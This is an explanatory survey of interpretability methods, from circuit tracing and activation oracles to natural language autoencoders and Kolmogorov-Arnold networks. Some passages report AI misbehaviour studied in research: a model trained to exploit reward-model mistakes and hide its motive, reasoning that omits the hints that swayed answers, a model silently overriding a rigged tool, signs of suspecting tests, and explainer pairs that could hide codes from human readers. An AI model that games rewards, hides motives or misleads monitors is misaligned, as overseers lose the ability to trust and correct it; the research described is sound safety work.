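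Lindsey and colleagues also had direct evidence that Haiku uses one entry in its addition table outside explicit sums. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. The year before the journal's first volume ends in 9, so adding 36 gives a year that ends in 5. When they replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

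### Replications and other models

A replication is most informative when researchers already know roughly what they should find. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The model should complete this one with a number above 11. Hanna and colleagues had already found neurons in GPT-2 Small that promote years later than the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

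Goodfire's replacement model predicted the right token 59% of the time, and the graph contained features that promoted later years. But the results were less tidy than those of Hanna and colleagues. Some of the most influential features promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year. Another affected the answer only when the war began in 1711, and another favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Goodfire chose all its features using a single prompt and suggests that combining several prompts might give a cleaner result. The replication is stronger evidence that transcoders find relevant features than that they recover the original mechanism.

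Anthropic released tools for making graphs of open models in May 2025, and other researchers have since extended the method. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a version of Google's Gemma 3 that accepts images, though human experts must still work out the final circuit. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) traces only the differences between a base model and a reasoning model, which avoids having to explain what they share.

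*DifFRACT* (2026) extends the graphs to diffusion models, which create an image by gradually removing noise. As the image takes shape, the influence on the result shifts from the part of the model that handles text to the part that handles the image. The graphs also helped identify which features to change when a model kept giving an object its usual colour. Using the graphs worked better than picking features that tend to be active together, but in one model the changes still destroyed a third of the objects.

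### Circuits made of neurons

Training transcoders takes a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder for a model with 9 billion weights would take about 3,800 hours to train on one Nvidia H100 chip. The model's own neurons need no extra training, but they did substantially worse than transcoder features in Ameisen and colleagues' tests.

Arora and colleagues argue that this comparison was unfair because it kept the neurons with the largest activations instead of those with the most effect on the answer. Their research group, Transluce, reported neuron-based circuits in November 2025. They estimate each neuron's effect by working backwards once from the output, holding attention and the other nonlinear steps fixed. On a standard test of whether a model matches verbs to subjects, as in "the parents are", about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost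 all of the model's preference for the right verb.

Arora and colleagues then asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method selected 257 neurons. From these, they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, matching those in Haiku: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capitals of other states.

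The agreement is striking because the two studies used different models and different kinds of component. However, Arora and colleagues knew which groups Lindsey and colleagues had found, and they left 234 of the 257 neurons out of the final picture. This kind of selection is less likely to explain a result across 50 similar questions, where changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital in most cases.

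Neuron circuits remove the error nodes but still hold attention fixed. Arora and colleagues also say that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they have since built a system that groups and describes the neurons automatically. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* tries to keep the circuits small from the start by training models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

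## Translating internal states into words

A person has to interpret even a small circuit, and an explanation written as a sentence would make this much easier. We can ask the model how it reached its answer, but its account may be inaccurate. Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of how it added 36 and 59 didn't match what Lindsey and colleagues found inside it.

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, which might make this text more reliable. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a test of open models on prompts that contained a misleading hint. In the 10,506 cases where the hint influenced the answer, the researchers looked for references to it in the model's thinking and in its answer.

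| Hint in the thinking | Hint in the answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 0.5% |
| No | No | 11.8% |

In 67% of these cases the answer did not mention the hint, and in 12% neither the answer nor the thinking did. The 12% figure is optimistic, because a model can mention a hint without saying that it changed the answer. The result also depends on how one judges the text. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automatic classifier rated 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful and another rated 82.6%.

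Other methods try to translate activations into words. They usually describe the whole residual stream at one token of one prompt, rather than a single neuron.

### The Jacobian lens

A transformer's last step turns the final vector into a score for every token. The logit lens, an older method, applies this step to the residual stream partway through the model and lists the tokens with the highest scores. It tends to produce nonsense in early layers, which may use different directions from the last layer to represent the same thing.

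The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), tries to correct for this. They calculated how a small change to the residual stream at one token would change the final vector at that token and at every later one. They averaged the results over many tokens in 1,000 texts, which gave them one table of numbers, J, for each layer. To read an activation h, one multiplies it by J and then applies the model's last step as usual:

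token scores = W · norm(Jh)

Here norm rescales the vector and W turns it into scores. The output is a ranked list of words.

Because the lens averages over many texts, its list shows which words an activation tends to make the model produce in general, now or later, which may not be the words it is about to produce. Suppose a small push in some direction raises the score for "rabbit" by 0.9 in a poem where the word fits the rhyme, and has no effect in nine other texts. The average is 0.09. A direction that raises the score by 0.5 in all ten texts averages 0.5, so the lens links it with "rabbit" much more strongly.

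When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, it wrote the numbers, while the lens listed words such as "halfway", "done" and "thoughts". In some safety tests, the lens listed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers ablated these representations, the model sometimes showed harmful behaviour that it had not shown before. The ablation result is better evidence than the list alone because it shows that the representations affected the model's behaviour.

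The lens lists only single tokens, so a person has to guess how they fit together. "Fake" could mean that the model represents the whole scenario as a test, or just that a document in it looks forged. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise. In *Circuits Updates* (October 2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey trace part of the problem to tokens that distort the average. Their improved version computes a separate average for each group of similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor lists.

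The forum post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports an outside test in which the older logit lens did better than J-Lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. These models are tiny by current standards, so the result may not apply to Claude, but it suggests the correction doesn't work everywhere.

### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its prompt and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put a placeholder token in the prompt for each activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". After the oracle's second layer, they add the activation v to the oracle's own vector h at the placeholder, scaled to the same length:

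h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracles were trained on about a million examples with known answers. Some questions were about instructions the model had received, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. The oracles also had to predict the words just before or after the activations.

Karvonen and colleagues then tried the oracles on models trained to keep a secret. In the game Taboo, a model gives hints about a word such as "moon" but never says it. The word isn't in the prompt either, so the oracle can't find it by reconstructing the prompt. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. But on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, having the model complete a user's message that begins "The secret is" worked better than the oracle, and this method needs no access to activations.

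*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that on many other tasks an oracle could reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that. An oracle can also guess from the question itself. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained oracles and found that simple rewording could shift the oracles' scores by about 10%. When they asked one about a model's reply to a question on bypassing electronic locks, the oracle invented a story about memorable brand names.

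### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, wanted descriptions that didn't depend on a question. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor tries to reproduce the original activation from those passages alone. A sparse autoencoder also rebuilds activations, but from a list of dictionary entries instead of English text.

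If h is the activation and ĥ the reconstruction, the aim is to make this error small:

error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

Training has two stages. The first is a warm start, which is needed because an untrained verbaliser produces nonsense. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses.

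The second stage no longer needs Claude's guesses:

1. The verbaliser writes several explanations of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor turns each one into a vector.
3. Each explanation earns a reward, which is higher the smaller the error.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write explanations like the ones that scored above average.
5. Gradient descent improves the reconstructor on the same explanations.

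The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because one can't change a word slightly, as one can a weight, and see whether the error falls. A penalty for straying too far from the style of the warm start helps keep the text readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the reconstructions improved but the text became garbled.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained. If always guessing the average activation gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The Claude NLAs scored between 0.3 and 0.4 after the warm start and later reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

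Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether a reader could answer questions using only the explanations, such as what the original text was about. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only a little. On the classification questions, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers note that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all these tests, so the results don't show that anyone needs an NLA to get the information.

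### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. The NLA explanations repeatedly mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and they confirmed this by finding such examples in the training data.

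In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 when the correct answer was 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem.

It is much harder to check whether a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the explanations contained signs of this suspicion in 16% of runs of a test of destructive actions in coding, although Opus never wrote that it suspected anything. The figure was 26% for problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% for ordinary conversations. The researchers took explanations from 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript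 if even one of them referred to a test. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing situations, but they don't measure how strongly the model suspects anything.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the measure by comparing tests with real use, steering the model towards or away from representations of being tested, and rewriting prompts to look more realistic. The measure generally changed as they expected, although some of the differences for rewritten prompts were small enough to be noise. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing only how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way. I think they are right. The checks show that Opus represents something that distinguishes tests from real use, but they don't show that this is a belief about being tested.

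### A game with a known answer

To test NLAs on a case with a known answer, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The model exploits the mistakes of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It had read documents, based on a made-up Oxford study, that described 52 such mistakes, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. It then learned to exploit 47 of them and to hide why it was doing so.

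An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model and succeeded if it found that the model knew it was exploiting these mistakes. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

This is a clear improvement, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. The researchers also had the advantage of knowing from earlier work which layer to look at. The output of an NLA for a later layer included some of the individual habits but not the motive behind them. When agents could search the pretraining data, which contained the fake study, searching worked well and the NLA didn't help.

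### Does a good reconstruction mean the text is true?

The reward depends on how well the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the text, not on whether the text is true. Šekrst and Geld give the example of an explanation with two parts. The first lists apologetic words that the activation responds to, such as "sorry", and the second claims that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. If the list of words is enough to identify the activation, replacing the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class might hardly change the reward.

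*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves more generally that no reconstruction score, however high, can rule out misleading text. Suppose the verbaliser swaps the words "Korean" and "Mexican" throughout its output, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reconstructing. The reconstructions and the score stay the same, but a person who reads the text will be misled.

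Training might still favour true claims in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim about the original text from an explanation usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But the effect was noisy, and the share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs for three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

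They also examined the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in their explanations had no support in the original text or contradicted it. For instance, one text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave it as Kristopher Ellis, among other names. Still, a language model that saw only the explanations answered 79% to 86% of classification questions about the texts correctly. The explanations usually get the general subject right but many of the details wrong. The NLA for Opus 4.6 has the same weakness. The text supported 64% of its claims about themes, but only 24% of its claims about specific details.

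The forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) tests this more directly by using false guesses written by Claude for the warm start and then training an NLA as usual. This NLA scored 0.68, almost as high as a normally trained NLA's 0.70, although 99.3% of its claims were false. Even for the normal NLA, only 7.6% of claims were true, down from 21% after the warm start. The model was small and its training data limited, but the result shows that the score depends little on most of the text. The false guesses had usually still quoted the last word of the snippet correctly. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each guess, which describes the last token, reached 0.67.

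Some details in a verbaliser's output may be wrong because the activation doesn't contain them. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed specific claims one at a time and found that the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of them. This is a lower bound, because the method misses some real dependence. But a probe that read the activations directly was also about three times worse at recovering specific facts than at recovering the general subject. A verbaliser that has learned to write specific sentences will tend to make up the missing details.

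Denamganaï tested how this affects someone who uses the explanations to check a model. For each of 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, a language model wrote short true descriptions, then altered one or two claims in each to make false versions. Another language model, acting as judge, read an NLA explanation and picked the description that fitted it.

A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge scored 0.615 with the right explanation and 0.563 with one from the wrong conversation, which is above chance because the true description sometimes stood out anyway. The right explanation therefore closed (0.615 − 0.563) / (1 − 0.563), or 12%, of the gap to a perfect score. For Gemma-3-12B it closed about 25%, and for both models the transcript closed nearly all of the gap. When the judge only had to tell which conversation an explanation came from, it scored 0.857 for Qwen. An explanation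 can be specific enough to identify a conversation but still help little in checking claims about it.

Anthropic advises people to look for themes instead of relying on single claims, and to use other methods to confirm what they find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims which recur at several tokens are more likely to be true. The advice is sensible, and it worked for the Russian replies. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, people most want to use NLAs to find hidden motives, where there may be no other method to confirm the result.

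It may be possible to reduce the number of false claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) made the explanations more accurate by adding a reward near the end of training for true claims about the text. When they used this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague.

Lek and colleagues instead changed the reconstruction task by giving the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to clean up. Suppose an activation could point up, down, left or right. A text that rules out up and down is informative, but it normally gets no reward because the best single guess is still no closer on average. If the reconstructor also has a noisy copy that points somewhere between up and right, the text helps by ruling out up. Their NLAs kept most of the gain in useful information, while unsupported claims increased less.

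### Hidden codes and guesses

The verbaliser and reconstructor could also hide information in the wording, as in the example with "Korean" and "Mexican". To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. None of these changes reduced the reconstruction score much, so a code that depends on exact wording or order is unlikely. But a faithful translation would preserve a swap between two nationalities, so the test would miss it.

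Dingeto looked for codes of this kind in small artificial models, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs of standard training, the explanations contained false words that the reconstructor relied on. A reconstructor that had never seen the pair's explanations relied on these words much less but still used the true ones. Denamganaï similarly replaced the reconstructor in two of Anthropic's released NLAs. The one for Gemma showed signs of a private code and the one for Qwen didn't, but both were poor at separating true descriptions from false ones. Codes are therefore a risk, but they don't explain most of the false claims.

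The verbaliser is a full language model, so its descriptions can also include guesses based on what it learned in training. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) finds that on some tasks, the verbaliser could have got everything in earlier methods' descriptions from the original text. In the auditing game, the verbaliser started as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, including what that model had learned about the fake study, so some of what it wrote could have come from its own weights instead of the activation.

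Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the verbaliser might infer things the activation doesn't contain, but expect it to have less scope to do so because it sees only one activation, not the whole text. Bazzani and Mossing provide some evidence that NLAs add something. They asked Qwen3-8B to estimate a blogger's age, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. It did better when it read NLA explanations of a few of its own activations than when it read the text. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better still from the text alone, so a capable enough model could find the clues there. The explanations may have helped Qwen3-8B partly because the verbaliser had already drawn the conclusions.

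### What an activation contains and what it does

Suppose a model is answering a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and an entirely true explanation of one of its activations mentions Texas. We would know that the activation represents Texas, but not how the model got from Dallas to Texas or whether its answer depended on that representation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs can't currently reveal the algorithm a model uses or how its representations combine across layers.

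Researchers can test whether an explanation's content matters by editing it. For the couplet about the carrot, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation and made matching changes elsewhere in it. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. Opus stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and often used "mouse" or "house", though the method worked only about half the time. In another experiment, a prompt offered a reward for even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made Opus give odd numbers more often.

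These experiments show that the edited content can affect the output, but they don't support the rest of the explanation or settle what role the content normally plays. Šekrst and Geld note that the model might react to the edit as it would to a different instruction in the prompt, whether or not the original state was a "belief" about rewards.

Explanations also do poorly at identifying what caused an answer. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square next to the right answer in the first 30 and next to a wrong one in the last. When the model got the last question wrong, they ran it again without the misleading square to see whether the square had caused the error. A judge tried to determine the same thing from the explanation. The judge's accuracy stopped improving after 100 training steps, and none of their changes to the method clearly helped.

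*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a broader test, in which a language model had to predict whether editing a prompt would change another model's behaviour. None of the three activation-based tools led to better predictions than reading the transcript. The tools' output usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but the NLA text stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit did change the behaviour.

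Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. That can't be the whole reason, because in a similar test with hints, Denamganaï found that a linear probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer. The NLA explanations of the same activations never mentioned the hint.

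## How a Kolmogorov-Arnold network is built and read as a formula

The methods so far try to explain networks that people trained without regard for readability. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) is instead designed to be interpretable. Each connection has a trainable curve instead of a single weight, and the nodes only add their inputs, with no ReLU afterwards. Each curve has one input, so it is easy to plot, and someone may recognise it as a sine or a logarithm. If someone can identify every curve this way, the whole network can be written as an ordinary formula.

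*KAN* (Liu, Wang et al., 2024) introduced the Kolmogorov-Arnold network in its current form. The design is based on a theorem from the 1950s that many researchers had dismissed as useless for machine learning.

### A theorem about addition

Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved that addition and functions of a single variable are enough to write any continuous function of several variables. For n inputs between 0 and 1, Kolmogorov's 1957 version is

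f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σⱼ Φⱼ( Σᵢ φⱼᵢ(xᵢ) )

The sign Σ means "add up". The index i runs over the n inputs, and j runs from 1 to 2n + 1. Each inner function φⱼᵢ turns one input into a number. Each outer function Φⱼ takes a sum of n such numbers and turns it into another number, and the total of these is f. With two inputs, there are ten inner functions and five outer ones:

f(x, y) = Φ₁(φ₁₁(x) + φ₁₂(y)) + … + Φ₅(φ₅₁(x) + φ₅₂(y))

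The inner functions can stay the same for every f, so only the outer ones need to change.

Multiplying two positive numbers, for example, takes just one outer function, because xy = exp(log x + log y). For 3 and 4, the logarithms are about 1.099 and 1.386, which add up to 2.485, and exp(2.485) is about 12.

### The objection that the functions are too rough

In 1987 Robert Hecht-Nielsen suggested that the theorem could help explain neural networks. Girosi and Poggio replied in the subtitle of *Representation Properties of Networks* (1989) that it was irrelevant. They explained why at more length in a memo that year, *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning* (Poggio and Girosi, 1989). A network that learns from examples needs fairly smooth functions, because otherwise a little noise in the input could change the output completely, but Kolmogorov's inner functions are extremely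 rough. The outer functions depend on f and are at least as complicated as f, so learning them is no easier than learning f.

A simplified version of the theorem shows where the trouble comes from. Schmidt-Hieber (2021), in *The Kolmogorov–Arnold representation theorem revisited*, packs all the inputs into one number by interleaving their digits. For example, in decimal, if x = 0.12 and y = 0.34, one inner function spreads out the digits of x to give 0.1020, and another turns y into 0.0304. The sum, 0.1324, contains both inputs, so a single outer function can unpack them and look up the value of f.

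Now suppose f(x, y) is simply y. The code 0.0999 unpacks to x = 0.09 and y = 0.99, while 0.1000 unpacks to x = 0.10 and y = 0. The outer function therefore has to fall from 0.99 to 0 between two neighbouring codes, even though f is smooth. Kolmogorov's own functions have no such jumps but are still very irregular. Kurkova (1991), in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, compares the inner ones to a staircase in which every step consists of smaller steps, and so on forever.

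No construction can avoid rough functions in general. Poggio and Girosi cite a 1954 proof by Anatoli Vitushkin that some smooth functions of two variables cannot be written exactly with addition and smooth functions of one variable. Kurkova answered that a network only has to approximate f. Smooth functions with adjustable parameters, which a network can learn, can approximate the rough ones as closely as needed. However, Kurkova's method can need a very large number of neurons, and the result isn't readable.

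Liu and colleagues, however, point out that a network need not keep the theorem's shape of two layers of functions with 2n + 1 nodes between them. They also expect most functions in science and daily life to be smooth and to have a sparse structure, in which each step combines only a few inputs. They compare this view to that of physicists, who often care more about typical cases than about the worst one.

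This is a bet about which functions people will meet. Liu and colleagues knew of no version of the theorem for deeper networks, and their own mathematical guarantee applies only if f already has a smooth representation of the right shape. But there are examples where depth clearly helps. Wang (2026), in *Singularity Formation*, a thesis by one of KAN's designers, describes two KANs trained on

exp(½(sin(π(x₁² + x₂²)) + sin(π(x₃² + x₄²))))

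One had two layers of curves with nine nodes between them, as in the theorem. Some of its curves oscillated wildly, and it began to overfit, improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones. The other had three layers, enough to square, take sines and exponentiate in turn. It learned smooth curves and had a smaller error.

### Layers of curves

A KAN layer is a table of one-variable functions. If xₗ,ᵢ is the value at node i of layer l, the value at node j of the next layer is

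xₗ₊₁,ⱼ = Σᵢ φₗ,ⱼ,ᵢ(xₗ,ᵢ)

Each value from the previous layer passes through its own curve on the way to node j, which adds up the results. Researchers stack more layers to make the network deeper, and train it with backpropagation like any other neural network.

A list in square brackets gives a KAN's shape. A [2,5,1] KAN has two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output, so it has 2 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 15 curves. A [2,1,1] KAN has only three curves, but it can compute XOR with one hidden node, whereas the MLPs at the start of this reference used two hidden neurons. The hidden node adds the two inputs, and the last curve rises from 0 to 1 as the sum goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 at a sum of 2. ReLU can't rise and then fall, so those MLPs needed a second neuron to bring the output back down.

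The curves themselves are splines, which are smooth joins of short polynomial pieces. Liu and colleagues write each one as

φ(x) = w₁ · x/(1 + e⁻ˣ) + w₂ · (c₁B₁(x) + c₂B₂(x) + …)

The first part is a fixed curve, much like a rounded ReLU, which helps training. The second part is the spline, in which each B is a fixed bump that is nonzero only over a short stretch, and the coefficients c set how strongly each bump contributes. Training adjusts the coefficients and the two scales w₁ and w₂. Because the bumps are narrow, changing one coefficient alters the curve only locally.

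A grid divides the range of x into G intervals. If the pieces are polynomials of degree k, the spline has G + k coefficients. The extra k coefficients belong to bumps that extend past the ends of the range. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) shows that without these bumps the curve tends to flatten near the edges. Liu and colleagues usually set k to 3.

### Finer grids and more parameters

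More intervals allow a closer fit. For example, when k = 1, the spline consists of straight lines between grid points. Suppose it approximates y² for y between 0 and 1. With two intervals, it passes through the correct values 0, 0.25 and 1 at the grid points, but at y = 0.75 it gives 0.625 instead of 0.5625, which is its largest error, 0.0625. With four intervals, the largest error is a quarter of that.

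For a whole KAN, Liu and colleagues proved that the error can be at most

C / Gᵏ⁺¹

provided that f has a smooth representation of the KAN's shape. With k = 3, doubling the number of intervals reduces this bound 16-fold. The number of inputs doesn't appear in the exponent, which is attractive because many methods need enormously more parameters as inputs are added. But C depends on f and can grow with the number of inputs. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the good coefficients.

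The software can refine the grid without restarting training. For each curve, it fits a spline with more intervals to the existing one by least squares, and training continues. Liu and colleagues call this grid extension. They also use grid updates, which move the intervals but keep their number the same. In an example from Wang, a grid of five intervals first covers −1 to 1. If the node's values start to range from −3 to 3, the grid stretches to match.

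Liu and colleagues refined the grid of a [2,5,1] KAN every 200 training steps. The training error dropped after almost every refinement, but the error on new examples began to rise beyond about 50 intervals. The network has 15 curves, so with 67 intervals per curve it has about as many coefficients as the 1,000 training examples. A network with more coefficients than examples can fit chance patterns in the data. A [2,1,1] KAN, which is just large enough for the function, reached a lower error on new examples.

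These coefficients make a KAN much larger than an MLP of the same shape. With L layers of N nodes each, an MLP has roughly N²L weights, while a KAN has roughly N²L(G + k) coefficients. If G is 5 and k is 3, a KAN layer that connects 100 nodes to 100 others has 80,000 coefficients, while the same layer in an MLP has 10,000 weights. To match the MLP's size, the KAN could have only about 35 nodes per layer. Liu and colleagues argue that KANs usually need far fewer nodes than MLPs, which also makes them easier to read. Their KANs typically took ten times as long to train as MLPs.

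### From trained network to formula

Liu and colleagues illustrate the reading procedure with data from the function

f(x, y) = exp(sin(πx) + y²)

An imaginary user, Alice, has the data but not the formula. She doesn't know what shape the network should have, so she starts with a [2,5,1] KAN, which is larger than necessary.

She first trains it with penalties that favour a few strong curves over many weak ones. The size of a curve, |φ|, is its average absolute value over the training data, and |Φ| is the total size of all the curves in a layer. If p is one curve's share of that total, |φ|/|Φ|, the layer's entropy is

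S = −Σ p log p

and training minimises

prediction error + λ × (sum of |Φ| over all layers + sum of S over all layers)

where λ sets the strength of the penalties. The penalty on size, known as L1, is similar to the one in a sparse autoencoder. Liu and colleagues found that it wasn't enough by itself. Two curves of size 0.5 have the same total as one curve of size 1 and one of size 0, so L1 doesn't favour either arrangement. The entropy is 0.69 for the two equal curves and 0 for the single one, so the second penalty favours the simpler network.

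The software then prunes the network. It keeps a hidden node only if the largest curve entering it and the largest curve leaving it are both larger than 0.01. In Alice's network, four of the five hidden nodes fail this test, which leaves a [2,1,1] KAN with three curves.

Alice now looks at the curves. They resemble a sine, a parabola and an exponential. Replacing a learned curve with a named function is called symbolification, and it has to allow for stretching and shifting. For a candidate function g, the software collects the curve's inputs u and outputs v and looks for four numbers that make

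v ≈ c · g(au + b) + d

It tries many values of a and b and finds the best c and d for each pair by linear regression. If Alice didn't recognise a curve, she could ask for a list of the named functions that fit it best.

Once all three curves have names, the only adjustable numbers left are the a, b, c and d of each curve. Alice trains these a little longer, and the error falls almost to zero. The software then prints the formula:

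1.0 · exp(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x))

At x = 0.5 and y = 1, the sine curve gives sin(π/2) = 1 and the parabola gives 1. The hidden node adds them to get 2, and the last curve turns this into exp(2) = 7.39, which is the right answer.

Readers shouldn't read too much into the 2 at the hidden node. If the sine curve were 3 higher everywhere, the node would contain 5, and a last curve of exp(s − 3) would still give 7.39. The formula as a whole is correct in both cases, and training could produce either set of curves.

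In this example, Alice can tell that she has succeeded because the error falls almost to zero. Liu and colleagues treat that as the sign of a correct formula, which is reasonable when the data are exact and come from a formula made of functions on the list. Measurements contain noise, so even the right formula would leave an error, and a slightly wrong one might leave about the same error.

A small error in matching one curve can cause a larger one in the network's output. If the replacement for the sine curve were 0.1 too high at x = 0.5, the output would be exp(2.1) = 8.17 instead of 7.39. *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) therefore inserts each candidate into the full network, adjusts its numbers there and compares the resulting errors. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) introduces the named functions earlier,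 during training, and *Symbolic--KAN* (2026) builds them into the network itself.

Some curves won't be on any reasonable list of candidate functions. When Liu and colleagues replaced the sine in Alice's function with a Bessel function, a wavy curve common in physics, the KAN still learned its shape. Symbolic regression programs, which search directly for formulas, would have failed unless someone had included Bessel functions in the search. The KAN at least provides a plot of the curve, which a physicist might recognise.

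### Multiplying with nodes that only add

KAN nodes can't multiply, so a KAN that learns f(x, y) = xy has to find a way around this. Liu and colleagues trained a [2,5,1] KAN on the task and pruned it to [2,2,1]. Its curves were straight lines and parabolas, and it used the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x² + y²)) / 2

When they built a multiplying KAN by hand, they used a different identity:

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

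Logarithms also work if one first adds a constant to keep their inputs positive. All three methods fit into a [2,2,1] KAN and give 12 for the inputs 3 and 4.

| Method | First hidden node | Second hidden node | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | x + y = 7 | x² + y² = 25 | 49/2 − 25/2 = 12 |
| Hand-built | x + y = 7 | x − y = −1 | 49/4 − 1/4 = 12 |
| Logarithms | log(x + 1) + log(y + 1) = 3.00 | x + y = 7 | 20 − 7 − 1 = 12 |

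The plots show which method a network uses. In the learned version, the curves into the second hidden node are parabolas, and in the hand-built one they are straight lines. Expanding either formula gives xy, which removes this difference. The simplified formula correctly describes what the network computes, but no longer shows how. The two XOR networks at the start of this reference differed in the same way.

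Training can apparently lead to more than one of these methods. A follow-up paper, *KAN 2.0* (2024), reports that a KAN trained on multiplication had learned the identity with (x − y)², but that this was far from obvious from the plot. If it takes some thought to recognise multiplication in a network with six simple curves, a larger KAN could be hard to read even if every curve has a name.

The pruned network for dividing positive numbers was simpler, a [2,1,1] KAN with two logarithms and an exponential that computes x/y as exp(log x − log y).

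### Adding velocities

Liu and colleagues also tried formulas from Richard Feynman's physics textbooks. One of them gives the combined velocity when something moves at velocity v relative to an object that itself moves at velocity u, both as fractions of the speed of light:

f(u, v) = (u + v) / (1 + uv)

If a spaceship travels at half the speed of light and fires a probe forwards at half the speed of light, the probe's velocity is 1/1.25 = 0.8 times the speed of light, not 1.

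Liu and colleagues first worked out by hand how a KAN could compute this. They counted five layers: two for multiplying u by v, one for taking the reciprocal of 1 + uv, and two for multiplying the result by u + v. After training and pruning, their KAN had only two layers.

In hindsight they could explain how two layers might be enough. Physicists convert velocities into a quantity called rapidity, using the inverse hyperbolic tangent, artanh. Rapidities simply add, and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, converts the sum back into a velocity:

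(u + v) / (1 + uv) = tanh(artanh u + artanh v)

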